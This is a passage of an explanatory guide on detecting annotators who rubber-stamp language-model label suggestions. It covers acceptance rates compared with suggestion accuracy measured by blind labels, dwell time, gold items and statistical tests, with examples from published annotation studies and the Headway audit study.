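# Detecting rubber-stamping of machine suggestions from acceptance rates, time per item and gold items

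## What rubber-stamping is and what traces it leaves

Companies and research groups that build language models pay people, called annotators or raters, to label data. An annotator might mark whether a message is abusive, copy a figure out of a table, or say which of two chatbot responses is better. Often a model answers first and the annotator only checks the answer. Say a rater is shown a user's question and two responses of about three hundred words each, with the left-hand response already selected by a model as the better one. The rater presses "accept" after three seconds. The database records a human preference, but nobody reads six hundred words in three seconds, so the label almost certainly reflects only the model's choice, even though the left-hand response may well be the better one.

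Real projects come close to this arrangement. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a dataset of human preferences about safety, annotators compared two responses that already carried safety labels from an earlier stage, along with comments from GPT-4. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of models that score chatbot responses, language models judged some responses correct or incorrect in batches before the annotators saw them, though the annotators still generally read the response. Simpler tasks show a claim and two buttons. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed crowdworkers a table from a company report and a greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The attraction is speed. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), the two annotators took about 50% longer when the researchers hid a model's labels, so the researchers went back to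 showing them.

### Rubber-stamping and anchoring

A suggestion is a label, preference or value that a model proposes and that the annotator sees before answering. The annotator accepts a suggestion by leaving it unchanged, and their acceptance rate is the share of suggestions they accept. Suggestion accuracy is the share of suggestions that are right, judged against blind labels, which come from people who have not seen the suggestion. Sensible people differ when comparing two responses, so for that task a suggestion is right if it matches what careful raters choose without seeing a suggestion.

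Rubber-stamping means accepting suggestions without examining the item enough to notice an error. How much examination is enough depends on the item. A glance may be enough for a five-word message, but a rater who skims only the opening lines of two long responses will miss a false claim near the end of either. The definition does not depend on intent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human review as degrading into rubber-stamping when items arrive faster than a person can weigh them. Beck and colleagues borrow a principle from survey research, that people try to spare themselves mental effort and may therefore accept a suggestion without checking it thoroughly. This can even be sensible for annotators who are paid by the item, because when the suggestions are nearly always right, reading each one costs them money and rarely changes anything. Jain, Bridgers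 and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that over-reliance often reflects a rational trade-off of this kind.

An anchored annotator examines the item, but the suggestion biases their judgement in its favour. For example, an annotator might read both responses to the end, find them close, and choose the left-hand one because the screen had already highlighted it, when they would have chosen the other without a suggestion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, shows this effect in medical professionals who had clearly looked at the case, since they had their own independent estimates. In their final answers, they gave the machine's figure nearly as much weight as their own. Much of the literature uses the term automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs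 while discounting information that contradicts them. The term covers both rubber-stamping and anchoring, so it is of little help in choosing a remedy.

A rubber-stamping annotator is not giving the item enough attention, so the sensible remedies are ones that get the item read: a slower pace, checks that matter to the annotator, and a screen on which correcting takes no more work than accepting. Beck and colleagues found that annotators who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggested one made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. They propose that one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections.

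An anchored annotator is already paying attention, and more attention probably would not help. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered students in Nairobi a bonus worth more than a month's income for correct answers to problems known to produce biased judgements. The students took about 40 per cent longer than with ordinary laboratory pay but were no less prone to anchoring. These were short laboratory problems with no model involved, so the result applies to annotation only by analogy, but it gives some reason to doubt that pay or exhortation will cure anchoring. The more promising remedy is to show the model's output only after the annotator has made a first judgement, as the project behind *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did. The annotator then has no suggestion to rubber-stamp when making that judgement, although a careless person can still answer at random, and the project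 loses much of the time that the suggestions were meant to save.

A team that confuses the two will either accuse a careful annotator of laziness or change the screen layout for one who is not reading it.

### Four outcomes

A suggestion is right or wrong, and the annotator accepts it or changes it. Beck and colleagues set out the four possible outcomes in a two-by-two table. The version below adds invented counts for a careful annotator who reviews 100 suggestions, 90 of them right.

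| | Suggestion right (90) | Suggestion wrong (10) |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotator accepts it** | correct acceptance: 87 | missed error: 2 |
| **Annotator changes it** | overcorrection: 3 | caught error: 8 |

Two rates follow, one from each column:

- missed-error rate = missed errors ÷ all wrong suggestions = 2 ÷ 10 = 20 per cent
- overcorrection rate = overcorrections ÷ all right suggestions = 3 ÷ 90 = 3.3 per cent

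Beck and colleagues call what the first formula measures undercorrection. The denominators are easy to get wrong. If an annotator misses two errors in 100 items, and only ten of the suggestions were wrong, the miss rate is 20%, not 2%. A caught error means only that the annotator rejected a wrong suggestion. With twenty labels to choose from, the replacement may also be wrong. With two responses, the replacement must be right unless the screen also allows a tie.

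If an annotator presses "accept" 100 times without reading, the top row becomes 90 and 10, and the bottom row is empty. The missed-error rate is 100 per cent and the overcorrection rate is zero. Yet this annotator's answers match the careful annotator's in 89 cases out of 100, and the shared answer is right in 87 of those.

An ordinary log records the item, the suggestion, the answer and perhaps the time. When an annotator accepts a correct suggestion, the recorded answer is the same whether they read every word or none. The answers can therefore separate careful from careless work only where the suggestion was wrong. Overcorrections are a partial exception, since an annotator who changes a correct suggestion has done something other than press "accept", but they are mistakes and so poor evidence of diligence. Better suggestions make rubber-stamping harder to see because fewer of them are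 wrong. If accuracy rises from 90 to 98 per cent, the number of wrong suggestions in a hundred items falls from ten to two.

The log shows how many suggestions the annotator accepted, but not which suggestions were wrong. To learn that, a team needs answers from outside the log. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which deals with safety-critical engineering, makes the related point that a recorded human acceptance does not by itself establish that the accepted item is correct. An accepted item can also be correct without anyone having examined it.

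A complete table does not explain why an annotator missed an error. Annotators would have missed some errors even without seeing a suggestion, because the item is hard or the rules are unclear. Jain and colleagues allow for this by comparing raters who saw the model's output with raters who worked unaided, on items the model got wrong. They measure over-reliance as how much worse the assisted raters did.

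### Three signals and what each can imply

The acceptance rate, the share of suggestions an annotator leaves unchanged, is the easiest signal to compute. It means little unless the team knows how accurate the suggestions are, because an annotator who accepts 95 per cent of them may simply be working with a very good model. If the rate exceeds the accuracy on the same items, some of the accepted suggestions must have been wrong. For example, if 90 suggestions in 100 are right and the annotator accepts 99, at least nine errors got through. This doesn't prove inattention, since anchoring or difficult items could also explain the errors. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) compared acceptance rates across rounds of work, because annotators who come to trust a model may start to accept more of its errors. Beck and colleagues mention a cruder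 check, looking for people who accept or reject everything.

Dwell time is the time that an item is open and in focus before the annotator submits an answer. It is the most time the annotator can have spent reading the item. Three seconds on six hundred words almost rules out a proper examination, unless there is an unusual explanation, such as the annotator having seen the item before. An annotator who takes three minutes may still have rubber-stamped the suggestion, since they could have been looking at a phone. Between these extremes, the inference weakens quickly as dwell time increases, partly because a good suggestion can shorten the work and partly because slower work is not necessarily better (Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time and accuracy).

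Gold items come closest to measuring the missed-error rate. A gold item is one whose right answer the team already knows and which it mixes into ordinary work as a check. The item has to carry a wrong suggestion, because an annotator who accepts everything unread will pass every gold item on which the suggestion is right. The team then observes whether this person accepted this error. It can only infer that the person accepts errors on ordinary items at a similar rate, and that inference depends on how closely the gold items resemble the rest of the work. Inferring inattention from a failure also depends on the choice of gold items. Crowdworkers in the experiment by Beck and colleagues caught wrong digits far more often than errors that only someone who understood the annotation rules would recognise, so a team that builds its gold items from the second kind may be testing knowledge rather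 than attention.

### Why unexamined acceptances matter

Preference labels like the one in the opening example are used to train chatbots. Developers train a reward model to score responses using many thousands of human comparisons, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. When annotators accept suggestions without examining them, the suggesting model's preferences and mistakes enter the training data as human feedback.

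Evaluating a model against labels that it suggested is circular, and the model will score well. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured GPT-4's labelling of conversation excerpts by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the model's labels were right with how many of the right labels it found. GPT-4 averaged .47 against labels from unaided annotators and .79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. Seeing the suggestions shifted the whole distribution of labels towards GPT-4's. Both anchoring and rubber-stamping raise the score, but anchoring probably explains more of this gap, because the assisted annotators did not fail comprehension checks significantly more often than the unaided ones.

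The usual quality checks can make rubber-stamping harder to detect. Many projects have several people label the same item and treat agreement as a sign of quality, but five annotators who each stamp the same wrong suggestion agree perfectly. A majority vote removes scattered individual slips but preserves an error that everyone copied from one source. Checking labels with a model has a similar weakness. In the procedure for *PKU-SafeRLHF*, GPT-4 first inspects a fifth of the finished labels, and a human team then re-inspects a tenth of the data in the batches that pass. Since GPT-4 also supplied comments to the annotators, it might well approve a label that repeats its own mistake, and catching the error would then depend on the human check.

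Later users of the data have little chance of spotting any of this. A preference dataset typically holds the prompt, the two responses and the label, often with timestamps. It usually lacks the time that raters spent on the task, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. The team that runs the annotation therefore has to detect rubber-stamping while it still has its logs.

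That team has to begin by measuring suggestion accuracy with blind labels for a sample of items, because no acceptance rate can be judged high or low without it. It can then compare each annotator's acceptance rate with the accuracy of the suggestions they saw, and look for dwell times too short for the length of the item. Next, it can use gold items with wrong suggestions to test directly whether the annotator catches errors. Before relying on the results, the team needs to know how often each signal misleads and how much annotators change their behaviour once they know about the monitoring. It makes sense to act on a flag only after that. A flag means that an annotator's record needs a closer look and is not a finding of misconduct.

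## Finding out how accurate the suggestions are

The team measures suggestion accuracy first, since it is the yardstick for every acceptance rate.

### Labelling a random sample blind

The team draws items at random from everything the model made suggestions for and gives them to people who see exactly what the annotators see, except the suggestion. Two people label each item independently, and a third, who doesn't see the suggestion either, settles their disagreements. After the labels are final, the team compares them with the stored suggestions. Disagreements between the first two people may be common. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, a second expert labelled 100 responses without seeing the first expert's labels or the model's, and the two experts agreed 77.5% of the time.

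Suppose the team labels 400 items this way and the final labels match the suggestions on 340 of them, for a suggestion accuracy of 340 ÷ 400, or 85%. The team also needs an interval, because another random 400 would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 400), about 1.8 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 3.5 points either way. Wilson's formula, which works better for rates near 0 or 100%, gives about 81% to 88%. With 100 items, the interval would be about 77% to 91%, which is too wide to be much use. Halving the width takes four times as many items. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, advise checking at least 500 items when estimating a dataset's error rate, or all of them if there are fewer. The median in the publications they surveyed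 was 200, and they found none that gave a statistical reason for its choice.

The same survey gives an example of how such estimates can go wrong. The creators of TACRED, a dataset for training models to recognise relations stated in a text, inspected 300 finished labels and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later estimated around 50%, using a smaller and biased sample. A third group checked the whole dataset and found that 23.9% were wrong. Klie and colleagues conclude that samples should be large enough, but sample size can't fully explain the low first estimate, because an error rate of 6.7% in 300 random items has a confidence interval of roughly 4% to 10%. The original inspectors probably approved labels that a closer look would have rejected, or applied a looser standard.

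Those inspectors were marking existing labels as right or wrong, which is quicker than labelling from scratch. This is a poor way to measure suggestion accuracy, because the checker sees the suggested label before judging the item, just as the annotators whose work is in question did.

Another shortcut, adjudicating only the items where the blind label and the suggestion differ, can only raise the estimate of accuracy. The expert can overturn a blind label in the suggestion's favour, but never looks at the items where the blind labeller and the model made the same mistake. Adjudicating disagreements is still a sensible way to improve a dataset, and an expert on the *WhoSaidIt* project adjudicated a subset chosen for its disagreements.

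### Why accepted labels cannot serve as the reference

Many projects already have thousands of labels that annotators produced with the suggestions in view, but comparing the suggestions with these labels only measures the acceptance rate, because a suggestion matches the final label exactly when the annotator left it unchanged. In the example, 60 of the 400 suggestions are wrong, so the model is 85% accurate. If annotators correct half of the wrong suggestions and leave everything else alone, they accept 370, and the team concludes that the model is 92.5% accurate. If they accept everything unread, both the model and the annotators appear to be perfect.

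*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) measured how large this distortion can be for parsers, programs that mark the grammatical structure of a sentence. For each of 360 sentences, one person produced an annotation from scratch and another reviewed it. Two more people each corrected the output of a different parser. Each parser's score was the share of words for which it got both the grammatical link and its label right. One parser, Turbo, scored 82% against the human-made annotations and 89% against corrected versions of its own output. The other parser also scored higher against Turbo's corrected output (85%) than against the human-made annotations (82%), so labels made with help from a different model are not a safe reference either.

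Berzak and colleagues checked whether the corrected output was better than what people produced unaided. Wherever the versions differed, they asked a fifth person to rank them without knowing which was which. On the links between words, these judges preferred the human-made version to Turbo's corrected one in 64% of cases. The reviewers also didn't seem careless. They were trained students with months of experience, and to discourage passive approval, they had to delete a mark beside each word to approve its annotation. Anchoring alone could probably have produced the inflated scores.

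### Errors in the reference labels

Blind labellers make mistakes too, and these shift the figure in a predictable way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to models that grade other models' answers. The same arithmetic works for people who check suggestions:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

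Here q₁ is the chance that a reference label confirms a right suggestion, and q₀ is the chance that it contradicts a wrong one. If both are 95%, a measured accuracy of 85% implies a true accuracy of (0.85 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90, or about 89%. That means about 356 of the 400 suggestions are right. The reference labels contradict about 18 of those and confirm about 2 of the 44 wrong ones, so 340 are measured as right. When most suggestions are right, most reference-label errors fall on right suggestions and make the model look less accurate than it is. A careful annotator who accepts 89% of the suggestions then seems to be accepting too many.

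The measured accuracy can also be too high, because some items mislead people and models alike, such as a sarcastic message that reads as sincere. If the reference labels confirm 97% of right suggestions but contradict only half of the wrong ones, a measured 85% means a true accuracy of about 74%. The team can estimate q₀ and q₁ by having experts work through part of the sample much more thoroughly. As Lee and colleagues point out, the interval must then widen to reflect the uncertainty in those estimates. When the expert check covers only a few wrong suggestions, q₀ will be very uncertain, and it may be better to spend the money on more careful adjudication from the start.

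### Easier items and updated models

An accuracy of 85% is an average, and it may not be close to the accuracy of the suggestions any one annotator sees. Suppose the sample of 400 contained 200 short messages, of which the model got 190 right (95%), and 200 long documents, of which it got 150 right (75%). Suppose also that two equally careful annotators get 1,000 items each, one mostly short messages and the other mostly long documents. Both accept every right suggestion and one wrong suggestion in five.

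| | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages / long documents | 900 / 100 | 100 / 900 |
| Right suggestions | 930 | 770 |
| Wrong suggestions | 70 | 230 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 14 | 46 |
| Acceptance rate | 94.4% | 81.6% |

The right benchmark for an annotator's acceptance rate is the accuracy of the suggestions that annotator saw, which is 93% for A and 77% for B. Comparing both annotators with 85% makes A look like a rubber-stamper and B look exemplary, although they are equally careful and B let through more than three times as many errors.

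To compute those figures, the team needs a separate accuracy estimate for each type of item, and these estimates are less certain than the overall accuracy. With 200 items, the interval for the long documents runs from about 69% to 80%. Assigning items to annotators at random avoids most of the problem because everyone gets roughly the same mix. If that is impractical because some annotators specialise in a language or subject, the team has to sample each type separately.

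The types of item that matter are not always as obvious as differences in length. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and a model's labels matched theirs much better where the five agreed with one another. The suggestions may well be worst on the items that people find hard.

A model update has the same effect as a change in the mix of items. If a new version raises accuracy from 85% to 93% halfway through a project, careful annotators will start accepting more suggestions, and anyone comparing them with the old figure will think they have stopped reading. A new prompt can do the same. The team should store the model version and prompt with every suggestion, and draw a new blind sample after each change. Comparing the old and new samples is a poor way to tell whether the change mattered, because two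 samples of 400 can easily differ by four or five points by chance.

### Tasks without one right answer

Careful people often disagree about which of two chatbot responses is better. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and pairs of them agreed only 56% of the time. On a task like that, it makes little sense to say that 60 of 400 suggestions are wrong. The team can instead measure how often blind annotators choose the suggested response. If they do so 70% of the time, an annotator who reads both responses and ignores the suggestion should accept about 70% of suggestions.

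The baseline has to be how often individual annotators agree with the suggestion, but published figures often measure something else, such as agreement with a majority. *STATe-of-Thoughts*, for example, reports that its model matched the human majority 72% of the time. A majority vote cancels out some of the individual variation, so a model tends to match it more often than it matches any one person. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns against comparing the two kinds of agreement directly. Suppose each blind rater independently picks the suggested response 70% of the time on every pair. A majority of five will then pick it 84% of the time. A team that used 84% as its baseline would not flag an annotator who accepts 84% of suggestions, even though that is 14 points above the rate for individual blind raters.

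Measured accuracy also depends on how ties are counted. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well models rebuild scientific figures as PowerPoint slides, an automated judge picked the same winner as the human annotator in 72.4% of cases where the annotator had a clear preference. But annotators had no clear preference in 1,280 of their 4,270 judgements. When ties were included as a third answer, agreement fell to between 51% and 53%, depending on how close the judge's scores had to be to count as a tie. If annotators can mark a tie instead of accepting the suggested winner, the blind sample must offer the same option, and the team must count ties the same way there as in the regular review.

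The *ReFigBench* figure has a 95% interval of 70.7% to 74.1%. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly resampling whole tasks rather than single judgements, because judgements on the same task are not independent, and treating them as independent would usually make the interval too narrow. Agreement rose with the gap between the judge's scores for the two versions. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which compares models that act as carers for people with dementia, shows a similar pattern. A model matched the majority of three raters on 81.3% of 400 comparisons, with the closest agreement on the easier ones. So an annotator will accept more suggestions, even when checking each one properly, if one version is clearly better in most of their pairs, just as annotator A did with short messages.

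Annotators also differ in taste. Someone who prefers long answers will often agree with a model that tends to choose them, even without looking at its suggestions. The team can allow for this by giving every annotator some items without a suggestion and measuring how often their answers match the model's. If an annotator's answers match on 70% of 50 such items, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so this personal baseline is only a rough guide until the annotator has done a few hundred.

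### How far visible suggestions shift the labels

Blind agreement is how often an annotator would agree with the suggestion if it had no influence on them. An experiment by Schroeder and colleagues shows how far suggestions can move people from that baseline. They recruited 410 crowdworkers according to their preprint, or 350 according to the conference version. The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19, vaccination and community support. Five people labelled each excerpt, ticking whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Employers" or "Mistrust or Skepticism".

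A control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw GPT-4's labels as a line of text below the excerpt, a third saw the same line with a note that the labels came from AI, and a fourth saw GPT-4's choices already highlighted in the form. The researchers also tested text suggestions from another model, Llama. They repeated the comparison between no suggestions and GPT-4's text suggestions on 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston, using a different set of labels.

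The measure for each excerpt was the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the annotators had also applied. The table gives the averages for the New York excerpts. The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions.

| How many of the five annotators had to apply a label | No suggestions shown | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least three | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
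| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

By the usual majority standard, blind annotators agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels, and annotators who could see those labels agreed with more than twice as many. Seeing the suggestions also inflated GPT-4's F1 score. Llama's rose by a similar amount, from .44 against the blind labels to .79 against labels from people who had seen Llama's suggestions. The suggestions changed conclusions about the conversations too. Blind annotators found four excerpts in which someone said they had based a vaccine decision on data, whereas annotators who saw GPT-4's text suggestions found 19.

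Annotators took longer with suggestions than without them. The control group averaged 54 seconds per excerpt, the group with highlighted labels 66, and the groups with text suggestions 78 and 79. Part of the difference may come from an extra question asking the assisted groups to rate the suggestions. Even so, people who accepted suggestions without reading should have been much faster than the control group, so these averages, like the comprehension checks, fit anchoring better than widespread rubber-stamping. The assisted annotators also reported more confidence in their answers.

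The assisted labels were not necessarily worse. When people have 20 labels to consider, they overlook some that apply, and a suggestion can draw their attention to them. On the *WhoSaidIt* project, which also allowed several labels per item, a model found examples that annotators had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish did not look vegetarian. On such tasks, blind agreement may understate how good the suggestions are. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert answers to compare with, so they could measure how much the suggestions changed people's labels, but not how much of that change was an improvement.

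### High agreement in the Headway audits

Headway, an American company with a network of 80,000 mental health providers, audits the notes that clinicians write after a patient's first appointment. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10 of its auditors before and after the company introduced AI recommendations. The auditors, all licensed therapists with at least three years of practice, marked each note pass or fail on 13 points, such as whether the clinician had recorded a history of trauma or made a safety plan.

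From April to July 2025, the auditors reviewed 9,711 notes unaided. In August and September, they reviewed 2,677 notes with help from Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic. For each of the 13 points, the screen showed the model's verdict and a short explanation before the auditor decided. Average review time fell from 8.77 to 8.06 minutes per note.

The average pass rate rose by only about 2%, but McLeod and colleagues report changes at auditor level that ranged from a fall of 35% to a rise of 35%. These changes were concentrated on the points where auditors agreed with the model at least 90% of the time. Where agreement was lower, pass rates changed little. Auditors began to fail many more notes on whether the treatment plan was based on evidence, and to pass more on histories of trauma, self-harm and harm to others. They agreed with the model very often on all of these points.

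The pattern suggests that the recommendations changed how auditors marked. Suppose an auditor's pass rate on one point rises by 20 percentage points and the auditor now agrees with the model on 98% of notes. If the notes were similar in both periods, the auditor must have marked at least 18% of the earlier notes differently than the model would have. But Headway didn't assign the recommendations at random, so a change in the notes or in the instructions to auditors could also have moved the pass rates.

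Even if the recommendations did cause the change, the agreement could mean either that the auditors improved or that they deferred to the model. In an invented example, auditors working alone pass 70 of 100 notes on trauma history. With the model's help, they pass 85 and agree with it almost every time. Perhaps 85 notes did meet the standard and the auditors had been overlooking 15 of them, since clinicians may mention trauma in several places in a note. Or perhaps only 70 met it, and the auditors now defer to a model that passes 15 bad notes. The pass rates and the agreement are identical in the two cases. Telling them apart would require independent answers for those notes, which McLeod and colleagues say they did not have.

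With little extra work, Headway could run the same model on the 9,711 notes that auditors had already marked unaided. This would show how often the two agreed when auditors could not see the model's verdicts, giving a baseline for measuring how much agreement had risen. To find out who was right, experts would have to mark a random sample of the later notes without seeing the model's verdict or the auditor's. The sample would need to include notes on which the auditor and the model agree, because they also agree when the auditor defers to a mistaken model.

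## Comparing an acceptance rate with suggestion accuracy

Once a team has measured how accurate the suggestions are, it can work out the smallest share of wrong suggestions that an annotator must have accepted.

### The fewest errors an annotator can have missed

Write p for suggestion accuracy, h for the share of right suggestions the annotator accepts, and m for the missed-error rate. The acceptance rate A adds up the two kinds of acceptance:

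A = p·h + (1 − p)·m

Suppose the suggestions are 85% accurate and an annotator accepts 97% of them. Out of 1,000 suggestions, 850 are right and 150 are wrong, and the annotator accepts 970. Even if those include all 850 right suggestions, the other 120 must be wrong ones, so the annotator missed at least 120 errors out of 150, or 80%. The general rule follows from the fact that h cannot exceed 1:

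m ≥ (A − p) ÷ (1 − p)

The true rate is probably higher than this minimum, which assumes that all 30 suggestions the annotator rejected were wrong. Someone who rejects 3% of items at random also has an acceptance rate of 97%, but misses about 97% of the errors. The team can estimate the annotator's rate more precisely by getting blind labels for the 30 rejected items. If only 15 of those suggestions were wrong, the annotator caught 15 of the 150 errors and missed 90%. This check requires few labels for annotators suspected of rubber-stamping, because they reject so few items.

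The minimum share of errors missed also depends on p, the accuracy of the suggestions. In the blind sample of 400 items, accuracy was 85%, with an interval of about 81% to 88%. If the true figure is 88%, the annotator missed at least 0.09 ÷ 0.12, or 75%, of the errors. If it is 81%, the minimum is 84%. Either way, the annotator caught at most a quarter of the errors. When the acceptance rate is below p, the formula gives a negative number, which is uninformative.

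Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use the same reasoning and also work out how accurate the final decisions can be. On tasks with two possible answers, an annotator who accepts 97% of suggestions that are 85% accurate will get between 82% and 88% of the labels right, so the review improves on the model by at most three percentage points.

### Why an acceptance rate near p is no proof of care

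The three invented annotators below all review suggestions that are 85% accurate and accept about 85.5% of them. The last column assumes each item has two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong suggestion always gives the right label.

| | Right suggestions accepted (h) | Wrong suggestions accepted (m) | Final labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful annotator | 97% | 20% | 94% |
| Annotator who distrusts the model but misses most errors | 90% | 60% | 83% |
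| Annotator who rejects at random | 85.5% | 85.5% | 75% |

The third annotator reads nothing and rejects about one suggestion in seven, which makes the labels worse than the unreviewed suggestions. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that, in general, people who cannot tell right suggestions from wrong ones will on average be no more accurate than the model, however many suggestions they reject. Some annotators may reject a few items to look careful, but an annotator can also reach a normal rate honestly, as the second one in the table does.

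Attitudes to AI probably account for some of the variation. Beck and colleagues found that crowdworkers with more negative views of AI corrected more suggestions, including more of the right ones, but were more accurate overall. Those with more favourable views missed more errors. This pattern rests on fewer than half of the annotators, because the rest did not answer the attitude survey. Still, it means that two equally careful people can have different acceptance rates, and that one person's overcorrections can offset the errors they let through.

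If suggestions are 85% accurate and an annotator accepts 85.5% of them, the annotator could be missing anywhere from 3% to 100% of the errors. An acceptance rate close to the suggestion accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that the annotator is catching errors, though a rate well above it is evidence that they are missing them.

### Better suggestions make a weaker test

Suppose the model improves until 98% of its suggestions are right. A careful annotator who accepts 99% of the right suggestions and 20% of the wrong ones would have an acceptance rate of about 97.4%. The chance that this person accepts 100 items in a row is 0.974^100, or about 7%. Even a flawless annotator would do so about 13% of the time, because that is how often 100 suggestions contain no errors. When accuracy was 85%, the careful annotator in the table had only about a 0.2% chance of accepting 40 in a row.

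The team therefore needs much more data. Suppose it wants an unbroken run of acceptances so long that a careful annotator would produce it less than once in a thousand attempts. That takes 44 items if the suggestions are 85% accurate and 265 if they are 98% accurate.

The minimum missed-error rate also becomes unstable when few suggestions are wrong. If 392 of 400 blind labels match the suggestions, the measured accuracy is 98%, with an interval of about 96% to 99%. An annotator who accepts 99% of the suggestions has missed at least half of the errors if the true accuracy is 98%. That minimum rises to about 74% at the bottom of the interval and falls close to zero at the top. An error of one percentage point in p therefore has a large effect when 2% of suggestions are wrong, though it had little effect when 15% were.

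*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on human oversight of AI in software security, proposes comparing a reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine that makes errors is not reviewing. This inference is sound when the reviewer has a long record, but too harsh when they have seen only 100 suggestions from a model that is right 98% of the time.

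Rubber-stamping does less harm when 98% of the suggestions are correct, because labels accepted without reading will also be 98% correct. It still matters if the project uses the labels to evaluate the model, because the project then needs annotators to find the 2% of suggestions that are wrong.

### Testing whether the excess is luck

An annotator may have a high acceptance rate because they happened to receive unusually good suggestions. A binomial test measures how plausible that is. The team chooses the highest acceptance rate it would tolerate, then calculates how often someone with that true rate would accept at least as many items as this annotator did.

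Suppose the team will tolerate annotators who miss up to 40% of errors. If they also accept every right suggestion, their acceptance rate is 85% plus 40% of 15%, or 91%. An annotator has accepted 194 suggestions out of 200. The chance of accepting k or more out of n at a true rate of A₀ is

P = Σ C(n, i) · A₀ⁱ · (1 − A₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. With n = 200, k = 194 and A₀ = 0.91, this comes to about 0.0007, or seven in ten thousand. Luck is a poor explanation.

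The team could instead have used the careful annotator's rate, 85.5%, as the benchmark. That would catch more rubber-stamping, but would also flag some annotators who are only slightly less careful than the ideal. The 91% benchmark misses more rubber-stamping. For example, an annotator who accepts 97% of correct suggestions and 60% of wrong ones has an overall rate of 91.5%, barely above the benchmark, and will usually pass. The test therefore works best against people who accept nearly everything, and will often miss someone who reads half of the items.

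The calculation treats the suggestion accuracy, p, as exactly 85%. If the true accuracy is 88%, the tolerated acceptance rate rises to 92.8%, and the probability of 194 acceptances rises from 0.0007 to about 0.009. A safeguard is to repeat the test with p at the top of its interval and flag only the annotators who still stand out.

An error in p also skews the test for every annotator. Suppose 200 careful annotators have each reviewed 1,000 items, and the team flags anyone whose acceptance rate is significantly above 85.5% at the 5% level. If the true accuracy is 88%, careful annotators accept nearly 88% of suggestions, and the test will flag about two thirds of them. When a large part of the workforce suddenly looks careless, the team should probably check p before it questions anyone. Comparing annotators with one another avoids this problem, but it cannot detect a team where nearly everyone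 rubber-stamps.

**Adjusting for the mix of items.** A careful annotator with annotator B's mix of 100 short messages and 900 long documents should accept about 816 suggestions: 96% of those on short messages and 80% of those on long documents. The standard deviation is

√(100 × 0.96 × 0.04 + 900 × 0.80 × 0.20) ≈ 12

If someone with this mix accepts 900, the excess is almost seven standard deviations.

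Separate rates for each item type can also show where the problem is. Suppose an annotator reviews 500 short messages and 500 long documents, and accepts 94% of the suggestions on the messages and 90% on the documents. The 94% rate is not a concern, because 95% of the suggestions on short messages are right. But only 75% of the suggestions on long documents are right, so the annotator missed at least 60% of the errors there. The overall acceptance rate of 92% would have shown only that the annotator missed at least 47% of all errors, without showing that the problem was in the long documents.

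Both calculations assume that items are independent. If many items come from the same conversations, the team should resample whole conversations, as ReFigBench did with whole tasks.

If the team tests 200 annotators at a 5% significance level and all of them are exactly at the benchmark, it should expect about ten false flags. At 1%, it should expect two. To keep the chance of even one false flag below 5%, the team can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by 200, and flag only annotators with a probability below 0.00025. It would then not flag the annotator with 194 acceptances, whose probability was 0.0007.

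The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of flags that are false, say to 10%. The team ranks the probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.10 × 1 ÷ 200, the second with 0.10 × 2 ÷ 200, and so on. It then flags everyone up to and including the last person whose probability falls below its threshold. The second threshold is 0.001, so the team would flag the annotator at 0.0007 if at least one other person had a probability as low. A team can reasonably accept a few false flags if it treats each flag only as a reason to look more closely.

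**Annotators with few items.** A newcomer who has accepted 20 suggestions out of 20 has an acceptance rate of 100%, but a careful annotator would do this about 4% of the time. A ranking by raw rate will therefore tend to have newcomers at both the top and the bottom. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each person's rate towards the team average, and pulls harder when there is less data:

adjusted rate = (items accepted + K × team average) ÷ (items reviewed + K)

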